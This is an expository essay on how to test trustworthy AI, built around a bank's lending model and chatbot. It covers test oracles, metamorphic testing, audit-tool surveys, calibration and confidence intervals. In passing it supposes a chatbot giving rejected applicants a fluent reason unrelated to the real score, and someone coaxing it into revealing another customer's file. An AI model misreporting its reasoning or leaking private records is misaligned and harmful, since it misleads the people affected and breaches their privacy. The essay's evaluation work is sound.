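# AI test suites: what a comprehensive test of trustworthy AI would need to include

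## What it means to test an AI model

Testing an AI model means looking for differences between how the model behaves and how someone requires it to behave. The idea comes from software engineering. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, applied it to machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them.

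In a bank's lending system, for example, one model takes an application (income, debts, years in the current job, missed payments) and computes the probability that the applicant will repay. The bank lends to anyone above a cut-off, and a chatbot explains the decision. The bank needs to test whether the predictions are right, and also what happens when an applicant types a yearly income into the monthly box or a recession changes who repays. Fraudsters will look for entries that raise a score above the cut-off, and someone will try to persuade the chatbot to show another customer's file. Rejected applicants, as Li, Qi and colleagues note in *Trustworthy AI* (2021), want to know why the model turned them down and what they could do to qualify. The chatbot may give them a fluent reason that had nothing to do with the score. A regulator may also ask whether women get fewer loans than men with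 the same finances.

### Metrics, tests and suites

A metric is a number that a tester computes from a model's behaviour, such as the share of past loans for which the model correctly predicted what the borrower later did. A test is a procedure that applies a metric to stated cases and compares the result with a threshold. For example, a tester might run the model on 10,000 of last year's loans and fail it if more than 8% of its predictions are wrong. A test suite is a set of tests that a tester runs and reports together. A testing framework is the rules or software for choosing, running and reporting tests, and may contain no tests of its own. A product is whatever a company sells or gives away under one name, and can include any of these. A product sold as a "fairness suite" may be four metrics with no thresholds, leaving the customer to decide what counts as failing.

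The decision about what score is good enough is easy to overlook. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has measured AI systems since it began evaluating fingerprint matchers in the late 1960s. The glossary in its *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) loosely defines a metric as a function from a system's possible outputs to numbers or categories. Such a function doesn't include a passing threshold, so a person has to set one based on their judgement about the system's use.

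NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) defines evaluation as any documented way of determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, in which a strictly specified, repeatable procedure measures stated characteristics. Scoring the chatbot on a fixed list of 500 questions is a test, while interviewing applicants about whether they understood its answers is another form of evaluation. NIST also separates verification from validation. Verifying the lending model means checking it against the bank's specification, while validating it means checking that it suits the bank's actual lending, so the tester has to know who applies and how staff use the score. If the specification is bad, a model can pass verification and still fail validation.

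Assurance is justified confidence that a system is fit for its use, based on test results and other evidence. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, distinguishes checking a developer's own claims from judging a system by outside criteria. Checking claims is easier because it lends itself to yes-or-no findings and consumer law already offers remedies against false claims, but it lets the developer choose what is checked.

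The word "testing" can refer to different work in the UK and the US. In CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025), a UK government blog post, testing covers the whole system and its infrastructure, evaluation covers the model, and the two together give assurance. The public-sector framework *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* makes the same distinction.

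### The model and the system around it

Although the terms are disputed, a model and a system are different things. In lending, for example, the model is the trained component that turns a loan application into a probability. The system is the model plus the software, data, users and controls around it, such as the web form, the credit-bureau feed, the cut-off and the loan officer who can overrule the score. If the system treats monthly incomes as yearly ones, it will reject nearly every applicant, even if the model is good.

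At a NIST meeting in June 2021, Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto warned that researchers test models directly at their inputs and outputs, so progress on a model may give no guarantee about the product that contains it (NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary*). Conversely, Sanjeev Mohindra of MIT Lincoln Laboratory pointed out that an input that fools the model need not fool the whole system, if a person in it notices. At the same meeting, Madeleine Clare Elish of Google described Sepsis Watch, a hospital tool whose model reported a patient's risk of sepsis to a specialist nurse. The nurse told a doctor, and the doctor told the nurse how to treat the patient. Because the patient's outcome also depended on the nurse and doctor, the hospital could not determine from the model's accuracy alone whether its patients did better.

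Models also differ in their inputs and outputs, and the bank could easily end up with five types. The lending model is a tabular model, which takes rows of named values and returns a category or a number. To read photographed payslips, the bank would need an image model, which takes pixels and returns labels, text or locations. A telephone line would need a speech model to turn sound into words. The chatbot is a language model, which takes text and produces text. Once the bank lets the chatbot request documents, update records and submit applications, it becomes an agent, a language model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. A tester then has to check what the agent did to the records as well as what it wrote. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building customised assessments, covers statistical models, language models,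 models that mix several kinds of input, and agents.

### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

*A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024) contrasts AI systems with a program that sorts numbers into ascending order. The sorting program has one correct result for each input, and any other result means a bug in the code. Developers judge an AI system by the proportion of its decisions that are correct, and nobody expects all of them to be. A single wrong loan decision may therefore be one of the errors the bank agreed to accept, say 8% of decisions, rather than a sign of a bug.

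The behaviour is also learned, so no line of the lending model's code contains a rule such as "reject people with two missed payments" that a tester could inspect or correct. When the model does badly, the cause may lie in the training data, the training program or the software library underneath it. Zhang and colleagues stress that errors in one can grow or disappear as they pass through the others. This undermines the usual tactic of testing small units before assembling them. Retraining on new data can also change the behaviour while the code stays the same.

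It is also harder to know when to stop testing a neural network than ordinary software. Programmers commonly measure how many lines or branches of code their tests have run. In a neural network, nearly every input runs through the same arithmetic, so a few inputs would run all the code but establish very little. Researchers have proposed substitutes such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's internal units that the tests activate, but Zhang and colleagues still listed the right criterion as unknown in 2019.

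Results can also vary between runs. The tabular model will normally return the same score for the same application until somebody retrains it. A language model usually draws each next word at random from a set of likely ones, so the chatbot can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A tester therefore has to ask each question many times and report how often the chatbot answers correctly. NIST warns people who receive such results that many findings will be probabilistic.

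### Testing without a right answer

The hardest problem is finding a correct output to compare the model's output with. Software engineers call whatever supplies the correct output a test oracle. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines the oracle problem as a situation where checking the result of a test case is extremely difficult or impossible. Machine learning is especially prone to this problem because people tend to build models to get answers they don't already have.

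The problem is acute in lending. A bank may wait years to learn whether an approved applicant repays, and it never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Its historical data therefore contain outcomes only for applicants whom an earlier process approved.

Testers who have no oracle to supply the correct outputs can pay people to label the data, but this is slow and often needs specialists, who may disagree. Ellen Voorhees of NIST told the 2021 workshop that information-retrieval researchers settle disagreements by taking one person's judgement as the answer, a practice that some language researchers have not accepted. Testers can also give the same input to several independently built models and investigate where their outputs differ. DeepXplore, a tool that works this way, exposed thousands of wrong behaviours in self-driving software, but it cannot expose an error that all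 the models share.

Metamorphic testing is another way to test a program without an oracle. The tester makes a known change to an input and checks how the output responds, without needing to know the correct output. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with the sine function. Few people know the value of sin(1.3) offhand, but sin(x) must equal sin(π − x) for every x, so a program that returns different values for the two has a bug. The same reasoning applies to a model that diagnoses skin disease from photographs. The tester runs the model on a photograph and on a copy made 5% brighter. Both show the same skin, so the diagnosis should be the same, and a different one counts as a failure even if no doctor has ever seen the photograph. If the model returns a probability, the tester sets a tolerance and requires the two probabilities to differ by less than that amount.

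A rule can allow the output to change in some ways but not others. For example, raising an applicant's income and changing nothing else should never turn an approval into a rejection, and the bank can check this on a million invented applicants overnight. DeepTest, another tool for self-driving software, altered road images in nine ways, including brightness, rotation, fog and rain, and found more than 1,000 erroneous behaviours.

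The method fails when the change alters the right answer. Brightening an already bright photograph by 5% turns the palest areas pure white, which can hide a faint lesion. A doctor would then give a different diagnosis, and so should the model, but the test would record a failure. Raising every applicant's debts by 5% causes the same problem, because it will push some of them over a limit that the bank means to enforce. The problem is worse with text, because swapping one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Testing Framework for Black-box AI Models* (Aggarwal, Shaikh and colleagues, 2021) describes how IBM's tool AITEST uses a language model to check that some of its altered sentences still make sense. Zhang and colleagues found that false alarms are common in machine-learning testing generally and blamed the lack of reliable oracles. Somebody still has to judge that the change in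 a metamorphic test is harmless, but one such judgement can serve for thousands of cases, provided that the tester looks at a sample of them.

Consistency also doesn't guarantee correctness. A model that labels every patient healthy will pass the brightness test. And in one experiment that Zhang and colleagues report, metamorphic tests caught only 71% of the bugs that researchers had planted in image classifiers. A test suite therefore needs tests on labelled data as well as metamorphic tests.

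A brightness test requires only the ability to send the model pictures and read its diagnoses, which testers call black-box access. With white-box access, called glass-box in some standards, the tester can also inspect the model's weights (the numbers set during training), its code or its training data. Aggarwal and colleagues write that black-box methods carry over between many types of model, while white-box methods can find more because they use the model's structure. Testers often can't choose which access they get. An outside auditor may only be able to submit applications through the application form. If the bank rents its chatbot from an AI company, even the bank has only black-box access to that half of its own system.

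### The six properties

The questions about the lending system fall under six headings. The definitions here largely follow Zhang and colleagues, who call accuracy "correctness" and explainability "interpretability".

- Accuracy is the probability that the model's output matches the right answer on the data it will meet in use.
- Robustness is the degree to which that accuracy survives when inputs or other parts of the system change or go wrong.
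- Security is the system's resistance to harm from people who manipulate it or gain access they should not have.
- Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand what caused a given output.
- Privacy is the system's ability to keep private information, including what was in its training data, from coming out.
- Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in how the system treats people according to characteristics such as race, sex or age.

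The fairness definition leans on the word "unjustified", and researchers have not agreed on what should fill it. Robustness and security overlap too, since an attacker can exploit any fragility, but a thief who copies a perfectly robust model has still breached its security.

This list grew gradually. NIST says its evaluations have typically measured accuracy and robustness, and that matters such as bias, privacy and model security were long regarded as outside the field. Research had a similar focus, with 93 of the 144 papers in the 2019 survey centred on correctness and robustness. That survey includes all six properties, along with efficiency and a measure of whether a model is too complex for its data. NIST's 2021 draft also includes the six, and adds reliability and safety.

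Later and more official lists are longer. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises the agency's 2023 list as valid, reliable, safe, secure, accountable, transparent, explainable, privacy-enhanced and fair. That list may change, because the page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) announces a revision, and in a July 2025 plan the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted principles in 2019 that cover the same technical properties and also include accountability, human rights and sustainable development. The European Union's expert group on AI published seven requirements that year, starting with human agency and oversight and including environmental well-being.

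The six leave out at least safety, human oversight and environmental impact. Environmental impact is the easiest to add because electricity use is simple to measure, though the result depends on the hardware as much as on the model. Human oversight is a property of the whole system, so testing whether a loan officer will overrule a bad score requires watching loan officers at work. Safety is the most serious omission. Tests of robustness and security cover part of it, but a chatbot could explain a refusal truthfully, leak no data and treat every group alike, and still send a desperate applicant to a loan shark.

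## The argument for a separate suite that covers every property

The bank could test its lending system with a fairness tool from one supplier, a security tool from another and a list of exam questions for the chatbot. The argument for using a single suite instead rests on four claims:

1. A model can be accurate and still fail on the other properties.
2. Existing tools mostly cover one property or one type of model.
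3. This division leaves some things untested and produces results that nobody can compare.
4. A single suite, separate from the developer's own code, would solve both problems.

The evidence gets weaker further down the list.

### An accurate model can still fail

Suppose the lending model gets 700 of 10,000 past loans wrong. Its error rate is 7%, so it passes a test that allows up to 8%. But if 1,000 of the applicants were under 25 and 300 of the errors were in their cases, the model was wrong for 30% of young applicants and about 4% of everyone else. Accuracy doesn't prevent leaks either, because a chatbot that answers every question correctly will reveal what someone's neighbour owes when asked.

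A tester can't infer a model's other properties from a good accuracy score, even for the newest models. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measured the reliability of agents as well as their accuracy. Robustness, safety and calibration (the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right) generally improved with model size, but consistency often got worse. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from one run to the next but in a different order, which would matter to a bank whose agent sometimes submits an application before checking who the applicant is. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, were generally more reliable than other models, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

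### What the existing tools cover

Many well-known tools handle one property each. IBM, for example, has released AI Fairness 360, AI Explainability 360 and UQ360. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes UQ360 as a tool for measuring the confidence of a model's predictions. Many tools are also limited to one type of model. Those for language models are numerous, and *LLM-FACETS* (2026), which presents another, notes that each addresses only part of the problem. The Indian IT company TCS argues for one framework to test security, privacy, explainability, bias and calibration. Its own framework covers image and text models but not yet tabular ones, so the bank couldn't use it on the lending model.

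TCS also says that no ready-made tools exist for testing properties such as robustness, privacy and explainability. That is wrong, as several surveys of the field make clear. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, collected 390 tools that people use, or could use, to audit AI systems. They also interviewed 35 auditors and tool builders at 24 organisations in North America and Europe. Of the 390 tools, 116 analyse how a model performs: 63 deal with accuracy or safety, 33 with explainability and 27 with fairness, with some overlap. A larger group of 184 helps organisations to choose and document standards. It includes 75 statements of principle and similar documents, and only 8% of the group come with any code or data, so most of them couldn't run a test on anything. (The paper's summary table gives slightly higher totals than its text.)

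The interviews are better evidence of the split than the totals. One auditor at a civil-society group wanted "tools that describe the non-fairness components of an audit". Another, in government, wanted a resource that also covered explainability, privacy and transparency. Meanwhile, that auditor's team was finding and combining open-source tools itself, which takes expertise that many organisations don't have.

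*Beyond Benchmark Islands* (2026) is one exception. It describes a suite of 100 scenarios, run on 13 AI systems, in which each of nine kinds of failure counts against one or more properties. The suite measures a broad range of properties but works only on agents.

A second large survey, *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026), analysed the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* as it stood in July 2025, when it had 938 entries. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Few entries dealt with explainability, digital security or environmental sustainability. This appears to contradict the first survey, in which Ojewale and colleagues found more tools for explainability than for fairness.

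The most likely reason is that the two surveys label tools differently. The OECD treats transparency and explainability as separate aims, and Papademas and colleagues kept its labels without checking them. Ojewale and colleagues count tools for exploring training data under explainability, and put fairness checklists under standards. The same tool could easily fall under different headings in the two surveys, so neither total reliably measures how well the field covers a property.

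Some entries aren't tests. The OECD states that it has not vetted the tools in its catalogue, and the additions in mid-2026 included a guide to writing prompts, the Australian government's AI platform (listed twice), and a program that looks for wasted water in Amazon's buildings, which is itself an AI system that should be tested.

The large number of tools doesn't show that each one is narrow either. In *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI*, a study by the research institute RAND Europe for the British government, Gunashekar, van Soest and colleagues (2024) found 233 tools in eight weeks, of which 163 were American, 66 British and four joint. They took the number as a sign of "a potentially fragmented landscape". But each of the 233 tools could in principle cover every property, or one could be good enough to make the rest unnecessary. The same study found that large American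 technology companies were building wide-ranging toolkits, which is evidence against fragmentation.

The number of tools also doesn't show whether they work. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, searched the research literature and kept 226 tools that give concrete instructions. They found evidence that the tool's creators had checked whether it was usable or effective for 82 of them, or 36.3%, and even a hypothetical case study counted as validation. (The paper gives the number of unvalidated tools as 151, but 226 less 82 is 144.) Other researchers may have tested some of the remaining tools later. Still, Gunashekar and colleagues also found little evidence that anyone had formally assessed the tools in their survey.

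Kuehnert and colleagues excluded tools they considered too narrow, such as those for one type of model at one stage of development, so their sample doesn't show how narrow tools usually are. Their finding on validation matters more for the argument, because a suite assembled from unvalidated tools would cover more properties without measuring any of them better.

### Gaps and comparisons

The division of labour can't fully explain what goes untested. If each of the six properties had an excellent tool for every type of model, the bank could run them all and leave no gap. Some tests are missing because they are hard to write. Papademas and colleagues suggest that explaining a decision or defending a system against attack often takes work specific to that system, which is difficult to turn into a general software library. Ojewale and colleagues surveyed existing tools and found few for privacy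 or for checking whether a product does what it is supposed to do, and only two for qualitative analysis, such as studying what users say about a system. Putting the existing tools in one package would make these gaps easier to see, but somebody would still have to write the missing tests.

There are also gaps across the stages of a system's life. Kuehnert and colleagues recorded which stages each of the 82 validated tools addresses, and a tool could address more than one.

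| Stage | Share of validated tools |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether AI is worth using | 17.1% |
| Turning the goal into a technical problem | 32.9% |
| Collecting data | 50.0% |
| Processing data | 53.7% |
| Building the model | 59.8% |
| Testing that it works as built | 47.6% |
| Validating it against requirements | 51.2% |
| Deployment | 23.2% |
| Monitoring | 26.8% |

Only two of the 82 tools cover every stage. One is the US Government Accountability Office's set of questions and procedures for auditors, and the other is a Microsoft checklist about fairness. Neither is a test suite that a computer could run. The tools are also mostly for technical staff, with 78.0% addressing developers' work and 9.8% addressing the communities that a system affects.

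The thin coverage after deployment is a particular problem because outcomes also depend on staff, as they did with Sepsis Watch. Kuehnert and colleagues cite a study of a child-abuse hotline in which staff who saw the same algorithmic output made different decisions. Similarly, the bank's lending model could score men and women fairly while loan officers overruled it more often for one group. AI Fairness 360 wouldn't detect this, and neither would a suite covering all six properties if it tested only the model.

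The evidence that results are hard to compare comes partly from how auditors work. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 people in which 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% used a standardised framework for the whole audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022), the original report of the survey, shows that only 56 of the 152 had ever taken part in an audit. If only those people were asked about frameworks, 7% is about four of them. The 62% is everyone except the 38% who said they used none of the tools on a list, so it doesn't show how much anyone relied on them. Despite these limits, the broad finding is plausible, because most auditors said they had built their own methods, often for a particular use.

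Audits are hard to compare when each auditor uses its own method, even if the audits are good. A common suite would solve that problem, but it would not make auditors publish their results. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Only seven supplied any documentation and four supplied results, and several said that client confidentiality prevented them from sharing.

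To compare models fairly, a suite also has to fix the scoring procedure, because the same model can get different scores on the same questions depending on how its answers are scored. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to score a language model on a multiple-choice exam. The tester can take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, or let the model write an answer and mark the text. Some companies that rent out models don't reveal the probabilities, so a tester may have to use the second method.

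A single suite is useful even when only one model is being tested, because it can run every test on the same version. Suppose the bank's data scientists measure accuracy in March. A security firm attacks the model in April, and the bank retrains it to resist the attacks. A consultant then tests the retrained model for fairness in May. TCS points out that training a model to withstand attacks can make it perform worse, so the March figure may no longer hold. The bank would have three reports, but no version of the model would have gone through all three tests. The bank could avoid this without a single suite by requiring all three testers to use the same version, but somebody would have to enforce that rule.

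### A shared structure with replaceable tests

The most basic objection to a general suite is that good tests depend on how people will use the model. Reid Blackman, who runs an ethics consultancy, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that a system can't be fair by every metric at once, so someone has to choose the metrics that suit a particular use. Several auditors who spoke to Ojewale and colleagues avoided ready-made tools for similar reasons, and one thought that using them "would just complicate that process".

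This is a good objection to one fixed list of tests. A fixed list for the bank would either apply photograph tests to a table of incomes or contain only tests so general that they found very little. It is a weaker objection to a shared structure, in which every system has to answer the same questions but the tests that answer them differ. To check robustness, for example, the bank could test its five types of model like this:

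| Model | Change | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Lending model | Alter the applicant's income by a trivial amount | Almost the same score |
| Payslip reader | Tilt the photograph slightly | The same figures |
| Telephone line | Add traffic noise | The same words |
| Chatbot | Misspell a word in the question | The same answer in substance |
| Agent | Make one request to the credit bureau fail | No application submitted without the credit report |

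Raza and colleagues propose a structure of this kind, which assesses every system on eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety (including security and privacy), fairness, transparency (including explainability), governance, human oversight and efficiency. Testers examine a language model's outputs, an agent's whole sequence of actions and, for models that mix text with images or sound, whether the different kinds of content agree. They can add tests for a particular use, such as whether a personal-care agent hands over to a human when the user is in distress. If no suitable test exists for a dimension, they write "not applicable" instead of zero. The framework has no standard formula for an overall score, so anyone who wants one must choose and justify the weights before scoring.

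Replaceable tests also help when a benchmark becomes outdated. Once test questions appear in a model's training data, the model may remember the answers, and its score no longer measures ability. Raza and colleagues discard a benchmark when their measure of this contamination reaches 0.40. A tester with a fixed list would have to keep using that benchmark.

The proposal has two large limitations for a bank. Raza and colleagues have not yet tested it on real deployments. It also has no track for tabular models, so it would leave out the lending model, which is the part of the system that decides who gets a loan.

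Flexibility also weakens the case for a common suite. If each bank can choose its own robustness tests, a pass means different things at different banks, and a bank that expects to fail can pick easier tests or mark a test "not applicable". A sensible compromise is a compulsory core for each type of model, with extra tests for each use. Banks would run the same core tests on all tabular lending models, under the same scoring rules, and could add tests but not replace any. Raza and colleagues do something similar for language models by naming a primary benchmark for comparison and usually a secondary one for wider coverage. Auditors seem to want both parts. Those Ojewale and colleagues interviewed asked for standards that were more specific to context and also covered more properties, which a fixed list can't provide.

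Another objection is that specialists know their subject better. A team that works only on attacks will know more of them, and learn about new ones sooner, than a team maintaining tests for six properties. To address this, the suite could run the specialists' tools instead of imitating them. It would then supply the common parts: which version of the model to test, which data to use and how to report the results. The suite would depend on other people to maintain the tools, which Ojewale and colleagues found to be a persistent worry. One auditor suggested putting expiry dates on tools.

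A widely used suite would also make the choice of tools matter more. Ojewale and colleagues found that the most popular performance tool on the code-sharing site GitHub was SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributed to a model's output. They cite critics who argue that SHAP is easy to misuse and may be unsuitable for telling people how to change a decision. Each auditor can now decide whether to trust it, but if a widely used suite adopted SHAP, the tool's faults would affect everyone who used the suite.

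Finally, a new suite might just add to the many tools that already exist. RAIUK's *Frameworks and Toolkits* (2025), from a British research programme on responsible AI, warns of "a growing paradox" as toolkits and frameworks multiply. A new suite would reduce confusion only if many people adopted it, and some have reasons not to. One auditor told Ojewale and colleagues that building the testing infrastructure in-house gave the team power within the organisation, because nobody could go elsewhere for a different verdict.

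### Running the suite apart from the developer

One reason to separate the suite from the developer's code is that a suite needing only black-box access can test models from many developers, which tests written into one company's software usually can't do. The other is conflict of interest, since developers who write their own tests can leave out those the model would fail, perhaps without meaning to.

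However, keeping a test suite's code separate doesn't make its evaluators independent. Costanza-Chock and colleagues describe an audit of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates. Outside researchers examined its code and tried the software on deliberately biased data. The company paid for the study, several of its employees were co-authors, and its marketing called the result a "third-party audit". Other researchers complained in an open letter. A standalone suite would not have prevented any of this. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that the evaluating institution must have no conflict of interest with the AI industry.

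Auditors outside the company that owns a system also tend to have less access to it. In the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 58% of contractors and 50% of fully independent auditors lacked the necessary data or technical access, while no in-house auditor did. Those figures come from small groups, but they fit the earlier distinction between white-box and black-box access. A journalist interviewed by Ojewale and colleagues thought limited access mattered less than it seems to, because a system affects people through its outputs and a company can control what an insider sees. That is largely right for loan decisions, but some tests do need to look inside the model. A standalone suite should therefore contain tests for both kinds of access, and its report should state which ones the tester could run.

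### Box-ticking and accountability

If a test suite is presented as covering everything, people may stop thinking once a system passes it. Papademas and colleagues warn of a "check-box oriented mentality" if organisations rely on audits of finished systems and neglect ethics during design. The World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis* found that incomplete or ineffective tools for governing AI can create false confidence. Ojewale and colleagues give the example of software marketed as able to predict criminality. It could get a respectable score from an accuracy tool without anyone asking whether such software should exist, and adding more tests would only make its approval look more thorough.

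Auditors disagree about how precisely regulation should define an audit. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing company, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she feared rules would define an audit too narrowly. Liz O'Sullivan, who runs another, feared that if the rules required audits without defining them, dishonest firms would rush to supply worthless ones. Of the people surveyed, 47% wanted regulation to define exactly what an audit involves, and 53% wanted only standards and guidelines.

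Both fears are reasonable, but narrow tools have the same problem. A bank with only a fairness tool can tick the fairness box and never mention security. In a suite with a fixed structure, the same bank would have to leave the security section blank or explain why it didn't apply. This is an advantage of a broad suite if readers see the whole report and not just the word "passed".

Even an excellent suite would not be enough to hold anyone to account. It tests for failures that somebody has already thought of, and rejected applicants may discover others. Reports of harm could lead to new tests, but when Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked auditors about such reports, 35% of the 46 who answered either left them out of their audits or were unfamiliar with them. Ojewale and colleagues found only 43 tools for discovering harms, 13 for campaigning about them and two for communicating audit results.

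Somebody also has to act on the results. Of 43 auditors in the survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues, 28 said they needed, and didn't have, a commitment from the audited organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 complained that they couldn't require changes before a system went into use. Eighty percent of auditors had recommended changes that the organisation never made.

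## Accuracy: how often the model is right, and how sure the tester can be

An accuracy score is the number of cases a model got right divided by the number the tester tried. What counts as "right" depends on the type of model. The score is an estimate of the model's accuracy across all the cases it will handle in use, because the tester tries only a few hundred or a few thousand cases.

### What counts as right

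Suppose 500 of the bank's 10,000 past loans ended in default. A model that predicts that everyone will repay is 95% accurate. It would identify none of the defaults but would still pass a test that allows 8% of predictions to be wrong.

Testers of classifiers therefore look at the two kinds of error separately. Anglin (2026) gives the usual definitions in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. Recall is the share of real positive cases (here, defaults) that the model finds. Precision is the share of the cases it flags that really are positive. If a second model flags 600 loans and 300 of them did default, its recall is 300/500, or 60%, and its precision is 300/600, or 50%. Its 200 missed defaults and 300 false alarms add up to 500 errors, so its accuracy is also 95%.

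Many testers combine precision and recall into F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.55 for this model. Anglin warns that F1 alone can hide low recall behind high precision, or the reverse. The bank should report both precision and recall, since a missed default costs it the money it lent, while a false alarm leads it to refuse a loan to a reliable applicant.

The standard metric for speech recognition is word error rate, which is the number of words the model substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words the speaker said. If a customer says "I can not pay fifteen hundred this month" and the transcript reads "I can pay fifty hundred this month", the model has dropped "not" and replaced "fifteen" with "fifty". Two errors in eight words give a rate of 25%. Dropping two polite words from an eight-word sentence gives the same rate but does no harm,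 so a bank should also count errors in amounts and negatives.

A language model can phrase a correct answer in many ways. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks (published sets of tasks with a scoring rule), of which 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching. Exact matching works for multiple-choice questions but would mark "twelve hundred pounds" wrong if the answer key has "£1,200". The alternative is to have people or another AI model grade the answers.

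For an agent, the tester checks whether it completed the task, usually by comparing the records it left with the records it should have left. Some tests give partial credit for completed steps. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that a plain success rate counts every failure equally, whether the agent used the wrong date format or deleted a database.

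### Calibration

The lending model gives a probability of repayment, and the bank acts on it, so the probability itself needs testing. A model is well calibrated if borrowers repay about 90% of the loans to which it gives a 90% chance of repayment. To check this, a tester sorts past loans into bands by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each band with the share of loans repaid.

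Suppose the model gave 6,000 borrowers an average 99% chance of repaying, and 99% did. It gave the other 4,000 an average of 94%, but only 89% repaid. The gaps are 0 and 5 points, which average 2 points when weighted by the number of loans. This average is called the expected calibration error. All of the error falls on the riskier borrowers, who are near the cut-off, and the average understates it for them, so a suite should report the gap in each probability band as well as the average.

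As well as calibration, the tester has to check discrimination, meaning whether the people who repaid generally got higher scores than those who didn't. A model that gave every applicant a 95% chance of repaying would be perfectly calibrated on these loans but useless for choosing between applicants.

Testers can ask a chatbot or an agent how confident it is and run the same check. The Princeton researchers found that most agents couldn't distinguish the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. They also found that mistakes in the answer key badly distort measurements of calibration, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident when the key is wrong. When they removed the faulty tasks from a customer-service benchmark, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

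### How many cases are enough

Suppose the bank requires its chatbot to answer at least 90% of customers' questions correctly, and it answers 92% of a random sample correctly. Whether it has met the requirement depends on the size of the sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for a score *p* on *n* cases is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If testers repeated the test many times with fresh samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. With 1,000 questions, the margin is 1.7 points and the interval runs from about 90.3% to 93.7%. The whole interval is above 90%, so the test supports the claim. With 200 questions, the interval runs from about 88.2% to 95.8%. The chatbot may well be good enough, but the result is inconclusive because the interval extends below 90%. At a score of 92%, the bank would need about 700 questions for the whole interval to be above 90%.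 Halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

This formula is unreliable for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with a known true accuracy and found that with 100 cases, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. If the chatbot gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though the chatbot could still get other questions wrong. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which works roughly as if the tester had seen two more right answers and two more wrong ones. For 20 out of 20, Wilson gives about 84% to 100%. For the chatbot's 92%, it gives 90.2% to 93.5% on 1,000 questions and 87.4% to 95.0% on 200, so neither verdict changes. The Wilson interval is just as easy to compute, so a suite might as well use it everywhere.

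The *n* in the formula is often smaller than the test set. Anglin gives an example with 2,000 texts, of which 300 are positive. Recall depends only on those 300, so a recall of 88% has a Wilson interval of 83.8% to 91.2%. With 30 positives, the interval would be 71.9% to 95.5%. A bank that tests a fraud detector on a million payments, 30 of them fraudulent, can estimate only very roughly how much fraud the detector catches.

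The same thing happens when a tester breaks a score down by type of case. The chatbot's 920 correct answers might consist of 855 out of 900 routine questions (95%) and 65 out of 100 questions about repaying early (65%). With only 100 questions, the interval for early repayment runs from about 55% to 74%. If a type of case matters, the tester should collect more of it in advance. Intuition is a poor guide to which types will be hard. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which summarises a February 2026 report, found that the difficulty ratings given by the writers of a science benchmark had only a weak relationship with what 22 language models found difficult. (Breakdowns by sex, race or age belong with fairness, and checking many groups produces false alarms, which matter when a suite combines its results.)

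### Clustered cases and repeated runs

The formula also requires the cases to be independent. If the 1,000 questions came from 250 customers and the chatbot misread one customer's file, it would probably get all of that customer's questions wrong. The test would contain less information than 1,000 unrelated questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Correcting for this clustering made the standard error (the quantity multiplied by 1.96) about three times as large. If clustering only doubled the chatbot's margin, the interval would run from 88.6% to 95.4%, and 1,000 questions would no longer be enough to show that the chatbot meets the 90% target. The correction is unreliable on small tests, where Bowyer and colleagues again prefer Bayesian methods.

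A model's score also varies by chance from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran 12 configurations of coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the models' temperature (which controls how randomly they choose words) to zero didn't remove the variation. Scores on individual tasks can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), one model scored 0.80 on an expenses task in one run and 0.10 in another.

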